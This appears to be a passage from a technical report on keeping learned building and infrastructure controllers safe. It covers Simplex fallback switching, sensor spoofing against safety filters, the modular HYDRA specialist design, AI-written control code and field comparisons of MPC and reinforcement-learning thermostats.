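The Simplex design replaces the whole controller when necessary, rather than changing individual actions as a filter does. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to work by Sha in 2001. A high-performance controller normally runs the equipment while a decision module monitors the state of the system, and a simple, verified fallback controller takes over when the system nears an unsafe state. The Trane plants' automatic return to their existing controls was a version of this design.

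In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. They ran the neural network and the safety functions in isolated compartments of one computer, so that an intruder who took over the network's software should not be able to reach the fallback. This protection does not depend on anyone understanding the network.

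The decision module has to switch while the fallback can still recover. Suppose a hall is warming by 0.5°C a minute towards a 32°C limit, and the fallback needs four minutes to stop the rise. The hall could warm by another 2°C in that time, so the switch must come by 30°C. More generally:

switching temperature = limit − warming rate × (time between checks + time the fallback needs)

| Situation | Switch by |
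|---|---|
| Continuous checks | 30°C |
| Continuous checks, thermometer reads 1°C low | A reading of 29°C |
| Continuous checks, hall warms twice as fast | 28°C |
| A check every 5 minutes | 27.5°C |
| A check every 15 minutes | 22.5°C |

Wang and colleagues compared their filter with a Simplex-style controller that switched to full cooling only after the hall had passed 32°C. The Simplex-style controller had about 70 times as many violations as the better filter, and a quarter of them were more than 7.6°C over the limit. This is weak evidence against Simplex, because the design is supposed to switch before the limit, but it does show how much the controller's performance depends on the switching threshold.

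Switching to the fallback early reduces the energy savings. If the module switches at 27.5°C, the learned controller cannot save energy by letting the hall run at 29°C. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) makes the general point that the learned controller's freedom depends on the range of states from which engineers can prove that the fallback will recover. The paper's design for mobile robots offers several fallbacks to widen that range.

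The module also needs a separate, lower threshold for switching back, such as 28°C if it switched at 30°C. With a single threshold, control could pass back and forth every few minutes, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between controllers can make a system unstable. Filters can have a similar problem, called chattering.

Frequent switching to the fallback can also cancel the energy savings. Suppose the learned controller uses 10% less energy than the plant's old rules, while the fallback runs at full cooling and uses 50% more. If the fallback runs for n hours a day, the daily saving is 0.1 × (24 − n) − 0.5n, measured in hours of energy use under the old rules. This reaches zero at four hours. If every switch starts a chiller that must then run for two hours, two switches a day are enough to cancel the saving. With the old rules as the fallback, four hours a day would lose only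 a sixth of the saving, but they might not cool the hall fast enough.

### When the controller and its protection fail together

A decision module may read the same falsified sensor data as the controller. If the hall is at 31°C and an attacker makes the thermometer read 26°C, the module leaves the learned controller in charge. A safety filter that predicts from the false 26°C reading will approve actions that overheat the hall. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) cites research on how stealthy sensor attacks can deactivate safety filters in this way.

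A plant with a second controller therefore does not necessarily have independent protection. In *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), a coverage monitor for specialist models can trigger the switch to the fallback. The paper calls for a safety case that examines shared sensors, power supplies, processors and communications. Identical backups are especially weak because they contain the same software faults. *GURU* reports that this is the main concern about shared failures in nuclear plants' digital controls, where the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise favours different algorithms or types of sensor over copies. In a cooling plant, the fallback could have its own thermometer and cable.

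Some filters can tolerate some false readings. They compute which plant states could have produced the readings if some were forged, then choose an action that is safe in all of those states. In a simulation in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), an attacker controlled five of the 11 sensors. The system left its safe region without a filter but stayed inside with any of three filters. The filter that needed the least computing kept the system further from the edge than the other two did. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems, which include data halls.

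These methods need a good model and plenty of redundant sensors. If there are only two thermometers and they disagree, the cautious choice is to trust the higher reading. An attacker could then switch the plant to its fallback at any time by forging a high reading, which would waste energy but keep the servers cool.

The fallback may also be slower than its designers expect. An estimate of four minutes might be right for a clean heat exchanger in spring but too short for a dirty one in August. If the fallback is a person, the time includes noticing the alarm and deciding what to do, and ten extra minutes at 0.5°C a minute would raise the temperature by another 5°C. A fallback that has not run for a year may have developed faults, and staff may have forgotten how to use it. Operators can check for these problems by deliberately switching to the fallback, including in hot weather, and timing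 how long the temperature takes to stop rising.

### States nobody has tested

A single failed metamorphic test proves that a model is inconsistent, but passing many tests does not prove that it is consistent. A network could behave sensibly at every tested point and still behave badly under a combination of load, weather and equipment faults that nobody tested. Hidden triggers are the extreme case, because attackers design them to escape tests.

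Run-time limits are most useful here because they also apply in untested states, as long as the sensors and the filter's model are accurate. But they protect only against hazards that someone has specified. For example, a controller could wear out a valve by moving it hundreds of times a day while keeping every temperature within its limit. Zheng and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect a problem only if it receives the relevant measurements, and that a threshold estimated from tests is not a formal guarantee.

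Once the fallback has taken over, someone has to decide when to reconnect the learned controller. If engineers do not know why it went wrong, they cannot tell whether it will happen again. A cooling plant can usually run on its old rules for a week while they investigate, though it will use some extra electricity. The decision is much harder for a grid that depends on a learned controller to respond faster than its operators can.

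## The case for modular models built by experts

Tests, limits and fallback controllers can restrict the effects of a mistake that nobody understands, but engineers still have to find the fault before they reconnect the controller. Some researchers think this would be easier if experts built the system as separate parts with stated interfaces. Engineers could then find and repair the faulty part without changing the rest. How well this works depends on what is inside each part and how the parts affect one another.

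### What "expert-built" can mean

Researchers use similar language for three quite different kinds of component.

| Component | What experts supply | What comes from data | What an engineer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The logic and its thresholds | Usually nothing | Every step |
| Physics model | The equations | A few constants | The equations and constants |
| Learned specialist | The training conditions, tests and validity domain | The rule that turns inputs into outputs | The validity domain and test results |

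ASHRAE Guideline 36 provides standard control rules for heating and cooling systems. *Automating Modelica Module Generation Using Large Language Models* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers build such rules in layers, combining simple logic, such as "and" and "or", into blocks that each control one chiller or valve, then joining the blocks into a whole system. One block turns a chiller on when its outgoing water exceeds the setpoint by more than a margin, and off when the water returns to the setpoint. With a setpoint of 7°C and a margin of 1°C, the chiller starts above 8°C and stops at 7°C. Without the margin, it could keep switching on and off.

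A physics model of a heat exchanger might calculate the heat transferred as a constant times the temperature difference between two water circuits. If a clean exchanger transfers 500 kW at a difference of 5°C, the constant is 100 kW per degree. If the fitted constant later falls to 80, scale is a likely cause. But a faulty thermometer that makes the 5°C difference read as 6.25°C would also give 80, so an engineer who understands what the constant means can still choose the wrong repair.

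For the invented cooling plant, a learned specialist might be a neural network that engineers trained and tested only at 70–90% load and 25–35°C. Its weights are as opaque as any other network's, so although a library of such specialists is modular, nobody can read it the way they can read rules or equations.

### Small networks joined by rules

*Architecture for Community-scale Critical Infrastructure Coordination for Security and Resilience* (Foreman, 2016) proposed an early design of this kind to detect attacks and faults at power, water and other infrastructure sites. Foreman was concerned that a neural network with well over 100 inputs and outputs takes away the certainty that industrial control depends on. The design therefore gives each control loop its own network, with far fewer than ten inputs and outputs. Each network learns the loop's normal states and flags readings that fit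 none of them. An expert system, a program of if-then rules written by engineers, then combines the flags and advises the operator.

In Foreman's example, a pump is turning much faster than expected for its flow. Pump wear or a badly calibrated flow sensor could explain this. If other readings rule out both, an intruder may be falsifying the data. An operator can follow this reasoning without understanding the networks that raised the flags.

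At each site, the system can read the plant's data but cannot send commands back, and the operator makes the final decision. Foreman reported no experiment, so it is unclear how often the rules would identify the right cause. Separate networks could also miss an attack in which every loop looks normal on its own but the combination is impossible, unless someone had written a rule for that combination.

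To keep up with wear, Foreman suggested retraining the networks periodically, for example by replacing 20% of the training data with recent normal readings. An attacker who changed a reading slowly enough could get false data into that 20%. Later proposals avoid this by never retraining a module once engineers have approved it, but then the engineers need new modules as the plant ages.

### Testing and changing one part

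A controller built from separate modules needs far fewer tests. If a controller has 12 inputs and engineers want to try five levels of each, testing every combination would take about 244 million tests. If the controller consists of three modules with four inputs each, full testing takes 625 tests per module, or 1,875 in total. The engineers still have to test the modules together, but they can concentrate on the few values that pass between modules.

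Those values also help engineers find faults. In the invented plant, one module could estimate the servers' heat in kilowatts, a second could calculate how much cooling they need, and a third could set the chiller. If the chiller runs at 58% when it should be at 76%, an engineer can check each intermediate value. If the heat estimate is right but the calculated cooling is too low, the fault is in the second module. This works even if that module is a neural network.

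Faults are harder to locate when learned components depend on each other's quirks. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes this problem, called entanglement, in an image-captioning system. The components' responsibilities were not clearly separated, and improving one component did not guarantee better captions.

For some controllers, engineers can verify a change by checking only the part they changed. In *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*, Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2022) represent a controller as a graph of decisions and actions. They define a module as a group of steps that has the same fixed interface to every step outside it, and prove that changing a module affects the rest of the graph no more than changing a single action would. Once engineers have verified the whole controller, they can replace a module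 and verify only the replacement. The paper demonstrates this with the control logic of a solar-powered drone.

The proof covers controllers that choose an action from current inputs alone. It does not directly apply to controllers that store past errors or blend several outputs, as some of the designs below do.

Safety cases can have a similar structure. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, propose dividing a safety case according to contracts, which state what each part guarantees. Pump experts could then write the pump section without knowing the theory behind the method. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) adds a section for each "refinement", the step that connects the guarantees of the parts to those of the larger system. The other sections can stay as they are if a new pump keeps the old guarantee,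 but someone has to recheck the refinement if the new guarantee is weaker.

It is difficult to write a contract that covers everything the other parts rely on. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) replaced one learned part of a system that detects cars and pedestrians. The new part estimated depth from pairs of images more accurately, with an average error of 1.21 instead of 1.28. Even after the researchers retrained the detectors to work with it, one detector's precision score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 for cars and from 34.4 to 27.6 for pedestrians.

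The new part was more accurate for nearby objects but less accurate for distant ones, and most of the cars were fairly far away. Both versions would have met a contract that promised an average error below 1.3. A cooling plant could have the same problem with a new load forecast that is better on average but worse on hot afternoons, so the forecast's contract should state the error allowed in each condition that matters.

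### Does specialisation improve security?

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues that large, general models are easier to attack. When a model has many parameters, honest training data vary in so many ways that poisoned records no longer stand out. Mixing data from many sources makes them even harder to find. This argument mainly concerns models trained on huge collections of web data, so it is weaker evidence about a cooling controller that learns from 50 sensors in one building.

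Their argument about access applies more directly. Engineers can give each module only the permissions it needs. A module that forecasts server load needs to send one number to the controller but needs no connection to the valves. An intruder who took it over could falsify the forecast but could not move a valve, and the next module could reject an impossible forecast. If one program both forecast the load and controlled the valves, an intruder who took it over would control the valves too.

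This protection depends on how engineers install the modules. If they all run under one account on one computer, an intruder may still be able to control them all. Running them on separate devices gives the operator more machines and messages to protect.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also discuss reasons not to specialise. One is Stein's paradox, a statistical result that when three or more quantities are estimated, a method that combines all the data can have a lower total expected error than separate estimates. A heatwave model trained on three days a year would ignore data on the same chillers from the other 362. They also warn that a tool fitted too closely to one setting may work badly outside it.

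They define a specialised system by how many tasks it offers to outside users, so such a system can still have trillions of parameters. This kind of specialisation may limit what an intruder can do with a system, but it doesn't make the system readable.

### Plain code written by AI

Experts' time is expensive, so some researchers would have AI write the modules and experts review them. Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, argues that language models should write deterministic programs for critical processes rather than control them directly, because the models' outputs are partly random. People should then decide whether to use the programs. Rivelli would require separate modules with clear interfaces, and comments that explain what each module does and how it serves the whole system. Engineers would test the modules, formally verify the most critical ones where possible,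 and monitor the program as it runs.

Engineers can read code and sometimes prove things about it, which is a stronger reason to prefer it than determinism. Determinism alone is a weak reason because a neural network with fixed weights is deterministic too. Rivelli acknowledges that even simple deterministic programs can behave in ways that nobody can predict without running them.

*Constructability*, an online forum post by Segerie and Gédéon, makes a similar proposal. An AI would suggest each change to a plainly written program, and reviewers would check the change before adding it. They describe their case as armchair reasoning. One of their examples is the chess program Stockfish. Before it began using neural networks, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. But chess has fixed rules and a program can easily play thousands of test games, while a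 cooling plant ages and provides few emergencies to learn from.

Segerie and Gédéon also built a small prototype that recognises one class of flowers using separate networks for petals, leaves and other parts. It was 76% accurate, compared with 92% for an ordinary neural network. They could swap one petal network for another with no noticeable loss, which is mildly encouraging for modular design. But they had to sort the image pieces by hand and did not test the idea on a controller.

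Another forum proposal, by Ivliev, describes a transparent AI system with four layers but includes no experiment. *Architecting Trust* presents its successor, which is also a conceptual design. Ivliev later called the full version "monstrously complex" and naive.

The evidence is better for AI that writes building controls. Wan and colleagues asked language models to write five control blocks, including the chiller switch described above. Success rates reached 83% with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and the failed blocks needed an estimated one to eight hours of repair. Development time fell from 10–20 hours per block to 4–6.

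People still had to check whether the blocks behaved correctly, because the models could not evaluate the simulation results. Reviewers looked for faults such as a reversed comparison, like one that closes a bypass valve when the water flow is already too low. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a reviewer who sees fewer of them may become less careful.

AI can also write the controller's whole decision rule. *Evolving LLM-Derived Control Policies for Residential EV Charging and Vehicle-to-Grid Energy Optimization* (2026) describes a language model that writes a Python function for charging a car at home, then revises it based on simulator results. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) points out that earlier methods of this kind used the numbers in the model's code without tuning them, which often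 led to poor performance, and adds an optimiser to tune them. An engineer can read the resulting thresholds, but may have no explanation for a particular value except that it scored well in the simulator.

### The HYDRA design

The HYDRA design, from January 2026, describes in detail how separate models could work together. Spotorno and Fröhlich (2026), in *Position*, argue against relying on one large model that is retrained as a machine ages. Retraining on new conditions can make the model worse at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. HYDRA instead keeps a library of small specialist models whose parameters stay fixed while the system runs, and changes only the weight given to each one.

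Some specialists learn from physical equations or detailed simulations, and others from the records of similar machines. A specialist joins the library in these steps:

1. Engineers declare its validity domain and the physical laws it must obey there.
2. They verify and test it before it runs on the real system.
3. They admit it only if its error on validation data is lower than that of any combination of the existing specialists.
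4. They freeze it, so that new data cannot change what they tested.

The comparison in step 3 keeps the library small and helps the selector, which has no basis for choosing between combinations of specialists that fit the data equally well. Engineers should probably make the comparison on data from the new specialist's own domain. For example, a heatwave specialist could look useless on a year of data because heatwaves cover less than 1% of it.

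The selector, which Spotorno and Fröhlich call the Governor, blends the specialists' outputs:

ŷ = π₁S₁(x) + π₂S₂(x) + … + π_K S_K(x)

Here x is the current state, Sₖ(x) is the output of specialist k, and πₖ is that specialist's weight. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. If a mild-weather specialist with weight 0.25 estimates that the hypothetical plant needs 50% output, and a hot-weather specialist with weight 0.75 estimates 76%, the blend is 69.5%.

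The weights depend on how well each specialist has been predicting. In the paper's main example, a car drives from dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of about 1.0, onto ice, where it is about 0.2. A single large model might estimate 0.6, which is wrong for both surfaces. In HYDRA, the dry-road specialist's error would rise sharply and weight would shift to the ice specialist. The blended friction estimate then goes to a conventional MPC controller, which calculates how hard to brake. HYDRA replaces the opaque model of the car and keeps the controller readable.

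The coverage monitor (the "Integrity Monitor" in the paper) tracks three quantities:

- **Weighted error, Σπₖeₖ**, where eₖ is the error of specialist k. If it stays high, no blend in the library explains the readings.
- **Entropy, −Σπₖ ln πₖ**, which measures how evenly the weight is spread. It is 0.10 for two specialists with weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and 0.69 if they share the weight equally. A high value can mean that the selector cannot tell which specialist is right.
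- **The speed at which the weights change.** Slow change suggests wear, and a jump suggests a sudden change in conditions.

If the monitor finds a serious problem, a fallback controller takes over, as in the Simplex design. Spotorno and Fröhlich argue that as the machine aged, a single large model would hand over control so often that the system would be safe but useless. This is plausible, but their cases are only illustrations, and they do not measure how often either design would hand over control.

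HYDRA resembles a mixture of experts, a common type of neural network in which a router sends each input to a few sub-networks. Developers usually train the router and sub-networks together, so a sub-network may not correspond to any condition an engineer could name. In HYDRA, engineers choose the condition first and test the specialist against it.

### What HYDRA leaves to its builders

Spotorno and Fröhlich use "certifiable" to mean that HYDRA should be easier to audit. They do not claim to have proved the whole system safe. Anyone who builds it has to show that the plant divides into conditions that small models can handle. A revised version of the paper says that endless growth of the library would be evidence against this assumption. Builders also have to set the monitor's alarm threshold, then measure the false-alarm rate on data they did not use to set the threshold. Proving that a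 system of neural specialists is stable remains an open problem.

Another obligation concerns the selector's sensitivity to small errors in the readings. The revised version gives this bound:

change in ŷ ≤ (L + B × G) × change in x

L is the most that any specialist's output can change per unit of x, B is the largest size of any specialist's output, and G is the total change in the weights per unit of x. Suppose two specialists output 40% and 76% at every temperature, so L is zero. If a 1°C error moves a tenth of the weight from one to the other, G is 0.2 and the bound is 76 × 0.2 = 15.2 points, while the actual change is 3.6 points. If the same error moved all the weight, the output would change by 36 points. Engineers who tested only the specialists would miss this sensitivity to temperature, and an attacker could look for the temperature at which the weights change fastest.

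### How safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Suppose a pump resonates between 40% and 50% of full speed, and the vibration damages its bearings. One specialist recommends 30% and another recommends 60%, both of which are safe. An equal blend runs the pump at 45%, which is in the damaging range, as is any blend that gives the 30% specialist between one-third and two-thirds of the weight.

HYDRA keeps the blend within the range spanned by its specialists, but that does not help here because the range from 30% to 60% includes the resonance. The set of safe speeds is not convex, so a speed between two safe speeds may be unsafe. Spotorno and Fröhlich warn about this problem, which they call the "superposition fallacy".

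Engineers could make the selector choose one specialist instead of blending. But gradual wear often requires a blend, and a selector that can only choose one may keep switching between two specialists that are each partly right. Spotorno and Fröhlich don't resolve this conflict, but one direction they suggest is to blend physical quantities, such as friction, and feed the result into a single model. In the cooling plant, specialists could estimate how well the heat exchanger works, and one controller could then choose a pump speed outside the forbidden band. The pump would still have to cross the band between 30% and 60%, so the controller should move it through quickly.

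Modules can also conflict without blending. The heat that water removes is proportional to its flow multiplied by its temperature rise. Suppose the servers need 100 units of cooling, which the plant provides with a flow of 10 and a rise of 10°C. To save energy, the chiller module supplies warmer water, which can warm by only 8°C more. That is safe if the flow increases to 12.5. Meanwhile, the pump module cuts the flow to 8, which is safe if the water can warm by 12.5°C. Together they provide 8 × 8 = 64 units, and the servers overheat.

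Each module would pass a test in which the other behaved as the tested module's designers expected. But each relies on something the other does not guarantee. Contracts could expose this conflict before installation, but only if the experts had written down what they assumed about the other module.

### How often a selector can switch

Switching between controllers can make a plant unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Engineers can rule this out in some cases by limiting how often the selector switches. They start with a function V for each controller, called a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the plant is from its target state. The average time between switches, τ, must satisfy

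τ > ln(μ)/α

α is the rate at which V shrinks while one controller is active, so after t minutes V is at most e^(−αt) times its starting value. μ is the largest factor by which the measured distance V can grow at a switch. V can grow because the new controller's function may give a larger value for the same state, even though the plant's state does not jump.

Each switch can multiply the distance by μ, and before the next switch the distance falls to at most e^(−ατ) times that value. The distance is sure to shrink over time if μe^(−ατ) is less than 1, which gives the condition above. If μ is 2 and α is 0.1 per minute, the average time between switches must be more than 6.9 minutes.

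| Average time between switches | Largest change per switch and wait | Largest distance after ten switches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | × 1.21 | 6.9 times the start |
| 7 minutes | × 0.99 | 0.93 times the start |
| 10 minutes | × 0.74 | 0.05 times the start |

A plant that switches every five minutes may still be stable, but this calculation no longer guarantees it. The revised HYDRA paper notes that the result applies to switching between whole controllers and does not cover blends or learned neural controllers in general. Engineers also have to work out α and μ from how the plant behaves under each controller, because tests of the specialists alone do not provide them.

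When the selector makes a mistake, waiting to correct it can let the temperature rise. A hall warming by 0.5°C a minute gains 3.5°C during a seven-minute wait. The condition limits only the average, so engineers could allow an occasional early switch. The system should always be able to switch to the fallback controller immediately.

### Wrong choices and missing specialists

A selector that relies on past errors needs time to respond. Suppose it gives the mild-weather specialist 95% of the weight when a heatwave begins, and each new reading is three times as likely under the hot-weather specialist. The odds against the hot-weather specialist start at 19 to 1, so it needs three readings to receive more than half the weight. With a reading every five minutes, that takes 15 minutes. A weather forecast could speed up the switch, but it would also give an attacker another input to falsify.

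The specialists and the selector also usually share sensors. If an attacker makes a 30°C day look like 20°C, the selector may give more weight to the mild-weather specialist. The water would soon become warmer than that specialist predicts, which should raise the weighted error. But an attacker who also falsified the water temperature to match the prediction could keep the error too low to trigger the monitor's alarm. To detect this, the plant would need a thermometer the attacker could not tamper with, as it would with any other controller.

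The monitor can be wrong even without an attacker. In the heat-exchanger example, scale and a faulty thermometer produced the same fitted constant. If the library has a specialist for each, they should share the weight, and staff could see from the high entropy that the cause is uncertain. If the experts considered only scale, the scale specialist would get nearly all the weight and the monitor would report a confident but wrong diagnosis.

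Unforeseen conditions are harder still, because a prediction error reveals them only after the specialists have started to fail. In a sudden freeze like the one before the CME outage, the specialists might predict the water temperature well until ice blocked a pipe. Checking the weather against each specialist's validity domain would give an earlier warning, because −15°C would probably lie outside every domain. That check would miss an unfamiliar combination of ordinary readings, such as a normal load concentrated in one corner of the hall.

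Experts could respond by adding more specialists, but the library might soon become too large to understand. If a plant has six conditions that matter, each with three levels, covering every combination separately would take 729 specialists. Even 50 specialists form 1,225 pairs, and engineers would have to check whether each pair is safe to blend. HYDRA's admission rule would reject many redundant specialists, but it doesn't limit how many the library can hold.

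Segerie and Gédéon list a related open question: whether people could still understand and maintain a system of many readable parts. Before buying such a system, a plant manager could test this by giving staff a simulated fault that involves two modules and seeing whether they can find it.

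## Expert-built and learned controllers compared

Few studies have measured what it takes to build and run a readable or modular model, or how much it helps. The most direct comparison is *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025), in which an MPC controller and an RL controller each ran for about a month in an occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana.

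### Two controllers in one house

The house is a detached 1920s building with 208 m² of floor space. It is heated by a heat pump, with electric resistance heaters as backup. Every hour, the active controller planned the next 24 hours and sent the thermostat a setpoint. The manufacturer's controls then ran the heat pump.

Both controllers predicted the indoor temperature T with the same kind of equation:

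C dT/dt = (Tₘ − T)/Rₘ + (Tₒ − T)/Rₒ + Q₁ + Q₂

C is the heat needed to warm the indoors by 1°C. Tₘ is the temperature of the building's heavy materials, Tₒ is the outdoor temperature, and Rₘ and Rₒ are the resistances to heat flow indoors from the materials and from outside. Q₁ is the heat from the heating system, and Q₂ is the heat from sunshine, people and appliances.

For MPC, an engineer fitted the equation in stages, for example by estimating Rₒ from steady nights, and then left it unchanged. The RL controller first learned to imitate the existing controls from a month of records. It then adjusted the equation and the weights it gave to energy and comfort every night.

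The trial therefore compared two ways of fitting and tuning a readable model. It does not show how an opaque neural network would have performed. The expert-built controller was arguably less readable than the learned one, because it predicted Q₂ with a separate machine-learning model.

Mulayim and colleagues modelled each day's energy use as β(x − x₀), where x is the outdoor temperature and x₀ is the same for every controller. The weather therefore cancels out of the comparison, and the saving is one minus the ratio of the slopes. For each degree the outdoor temperature fell, daily energy use rose by 5.25 kWh under the ordinary thermostat schedule, 4.29 kWh under MPC and 4.14 kWh under RL. The estimated savings were 18% for MPC (95% confidence interval 4–31%) and 21% for RL (3–38%).

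The difference between the two controllers was not statistically significant. They also ran in different winters, MPC in 2023 and RL in 2025, with 23 usable days each.

Much of RL's saving came from keeping the house colder. The indoor temperature averaged 18.3°C under RL, 19.1°C under MPC and 19.9°C under the ordinary schedule, while the occupants' chosen temperatures averaged 19.5°C. When the researchers compared energy use at the same difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, the saving fell to 11% for MPC and 8% for RL.

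A standard comfort formula predicted that 14% of people would be dissatisfied under RL and 10% under MPC. The usual limit is 10%. The occupants complained three times during the RL trial. One complaint came on the second day, when the house got cold before the controller had learned to give comfort more weight. The other two, about three weeks later, are weak evidence against the controller because the house was at 18°C, the temperature the occupants had chosen for those hours.

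The readable equation did make a fault visible. One of the RL controller's parameters, the effective area through which sunshine warms the house, drifted below zero. Anyone who reads the parameters can see that this is impossible, because it would mean that sunshine cools the house. A neural network could learn the same mistake without any single number showing it.

The cause was harder to find. Mulayim and colleagues suggest that the indoor temperature varied too little for the controller to learn from. The thermostat also used its own sensor, in a different place from the controller's, and often stopped the heating early. They had no clear explanation for why the weight on the heat pump's energy use fell to zero.

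Failed connections and measurement faults interrupted the RL controller five times, for about seven days in total. A lost or altered command can corrupt a controller that is still learning, so the researchers recommend that the controller read the setpoint back from the thermostat before learning from the result. This would detect a command altered by an attacker, unless the attacker could also falsify the thermostat's reply.

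### The computing cost of traceable models

*White-Box Neural Ensemble for Vehicular Plasticity* (Spotorno, Wagner and Fröhlich, 2026) measured how much computation a controller designed for auditing requires. The study used simulated model racing cars, not cooling plants or power grids. The controller follows the HYDRA design, with an MPC controller and eight specialist neural networks, each trained for one combination of conditions such as grip, mass and drag.

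Engineers normally compile such models into fast machine code. Spotorno and colleagues instead kept every calculation in a symbolic graph, so that an auditor could trace any slope the optimiser used back to a particular specialist. Each decision then took more than half a second, which was 72 times as long as with compiled physical equations for one car and 102 times as long for the other. The controller had to act every 20 milliseconds, so the researchers paused the simulated clock while it calculated.

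These figures are a poor measure of how much time readability adds. The comparison replaced equations with neural networks and compiled code with a symbolic graph at the same time, and the paper gives no time for the same networks in compiled form. Engineers can also read the fast baseline, a set of physical equations, more easily than eight networks.

The blending helped when conditions changed. After a sudden loss of grip, it reduced the typical position error by 18%, from 9.3 to 7.6 cm. With specialists made of exact equations instead of networks, the error fell by about half, from 12.1 to 6.2 cm. With poorly trained networks, the error was still more than a metre after blending, so specialists need to be accurate as well as frozen and labelled.

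The delay would matter much less in a cooling plant. A controller that acts every five minutes could spend half a second on each decision, and even a model 100 times slower would finish in 50 seconds. The same delay could be a problem for grid controls that must respond within seconds.

The limits on what an auditor can learn would probably apply in a cooling plant too. Spotorno and colleagues acknowledge that the networks' weights remain "semantically opaque". An auditor could find that a hot-weather specialist supplied 70% of a prediction, but not why that specialist predicted what it did.

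### Physics inside a trainable model

Some researchers build known physics into a model and let it learn the rest from data. *New Method for Automated Control Leverages Advances in AI* (2020), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the US, describes the lab's early work of this kind. The researchers represented known physical relationships as separate layers of a neural network, so only the other layers had to learn from data. In a cooling plant, one layer could multiply the temperature difference across a heat exchanger by a fitted constant, while another learned how much heat the servers produce. In PNNL's test on a building's heating and cooling, the best models had expert knowledge built into their structure.

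Engineers can also use a model like this to train a controller, a method called differentiable predictive control. Training looks for the policy parameters θ that

minimise the average of Σ c(xₜ, uₜ), where uₜ = π(xₜ; θ) and xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, uₜ)

Here x is the state of the building, u is the action, c is the cost of electricity and discomfort, and F is the building model. Every step is a formula, so a computer can calculate exactly how a small change in θ would change the day's cost, whereas RL has to estimate this from trial runs.

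Suppose raising the output of the invented plant's chiller by one percentage point uses 1 more unit of electricity and keeps the water 0.1°C cooler. If each degree of overheating is penalized as heavily as 30 units of electricity, the increase avoids a penalty of 3 units, so training raises the output. If the model wrongly gives the effect as 0.02°C, the increase appears to avoid a penalty of only 0.6 units, so training lowers the output, even if the calculation is exact.

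In *From Model-Based to Model-Free*, Biagioni, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared differentiable control with six other methods on a simulated five-room office. They trained the learned controllers on July weather and tested every controller on August weather. When electricity prices changed every hour, differentiable control cost 3.4% more than the best possible plan, and MPC that looked four hours ahead cost 3.5% more. Differentiable control took 69 minutes to train, while RL took four hours on twice as much hardware. Once trained, differentiable control made each decision in about 3 milliseconds and MPC took 1.7 seconds, both fast enough for a controller that acts every five minutes.

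The learned controllers did worse on unusually hot days when the building also had to stay below a power limit. The table gives their costs on the hottest day, which was hotter than any day in the training data.

| Controller | Cost on the hottest day |
|---|---|
| Best possible plan | 622 |
| MPC with a simplified model | 2,419 |
| Differentiable predictive control | 3,842 |
| RL | 4,305 |

The learned controllers did not cool the building enough before the power limit tightened. The heat did not cause unusual costs when the building only had to respond to prices, so unfamiliar weather seems to matter most when there is little spare capacity.

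This result favours MPC, but Biagioni and colleagues made the test easier for it by assuming that the building model and the weather forecasts had no errors. In a real heatwave, the forecasts might be wrong, and so might the model's equations, especially if an engineer had fitted them in mild weather.

Differentiable control also produces an opaque controller. Its policy in the office was a neural network with up to 512 units in each of two hidden layers. The physical model of the building was used only to train the network, so an engineer who understood the model's equations still could not interpret the policy.

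*BESTOpt* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a framework for simulating and controlling groups of buildings, keeps the physical structure while the model runs. It divides the model into modules for buildings, heating and cooling equipment, batteries and controllers. Apart from shared inputs such as the weather, a module can receive data only from its own level or a higher one, which makes it easier to trace where a command came from. Inside each building model, separate neural networks learn different parts of the heat flow, and training penalises results that conflict with physics.

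Jiang and colleagues tested this building model by switching off the cooling in summer, a condition absent from its training data. An ordinary neural network badly underestimated how much the room would warm, while the modular one tracked the rise. This is only one example, but a plant's engineers would want a model to predict the effects of this kind of cooling failure.

The modular networks trained in less than five minutes per house on three months of data, although training took much longer for buildings with many rooms. The examples used simple rule-based controllers in simulated buildings, so they do not show whether BESTOpt saves energy. Jiang and colleagues also leave open whether adding physics to a learned model helps with equipment such as chillers, where ordinary equations may be accurate enough.

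A model trained with a penalty for breaking physical laws can still break them, as Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out. An operator who needs a guarantee has to enforce those laws in the model's structure or check each output.

### The labour of expert modelling

The main practical objection to expert-built models is the need for experts to build them. In 2020, PNNL said this need restricted automated control to systems where small improvements bring large economic benefits.

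The Indiana trial provides some of the few published figures on this labour. The MPC system took a doctoral student about 190 working days. About 150 of these went on databases, software and sensors that the RL project later reused, and 20 went on fitting models of the house and its equipment. The RL system took about 45 days, but comparing the totals would be unfair because it reused so much of the MPC work.

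Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up another house would take nine engineer-days for MPC and six for RL. Sensors and connections would take four days in either case, leaving five days of control work for MPC and two for RL. These figures are the researchers' judgement and assume that records from an existing controller are available. When the team later reused its MPC software to cool the same house, the work took only two days, but the model was not accurate enough to match the earlier savings. This means at least some of the expert's time had improved the controller.

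A day of an engineer's time can cost more than $1,000 in the US, which the researchers equate to several years of energy savings in a typical home. If a day costs as much as four years of savings, RL would take 24 years to pay for itself and MPC 36 years, too long to make either worth installing in a single house.

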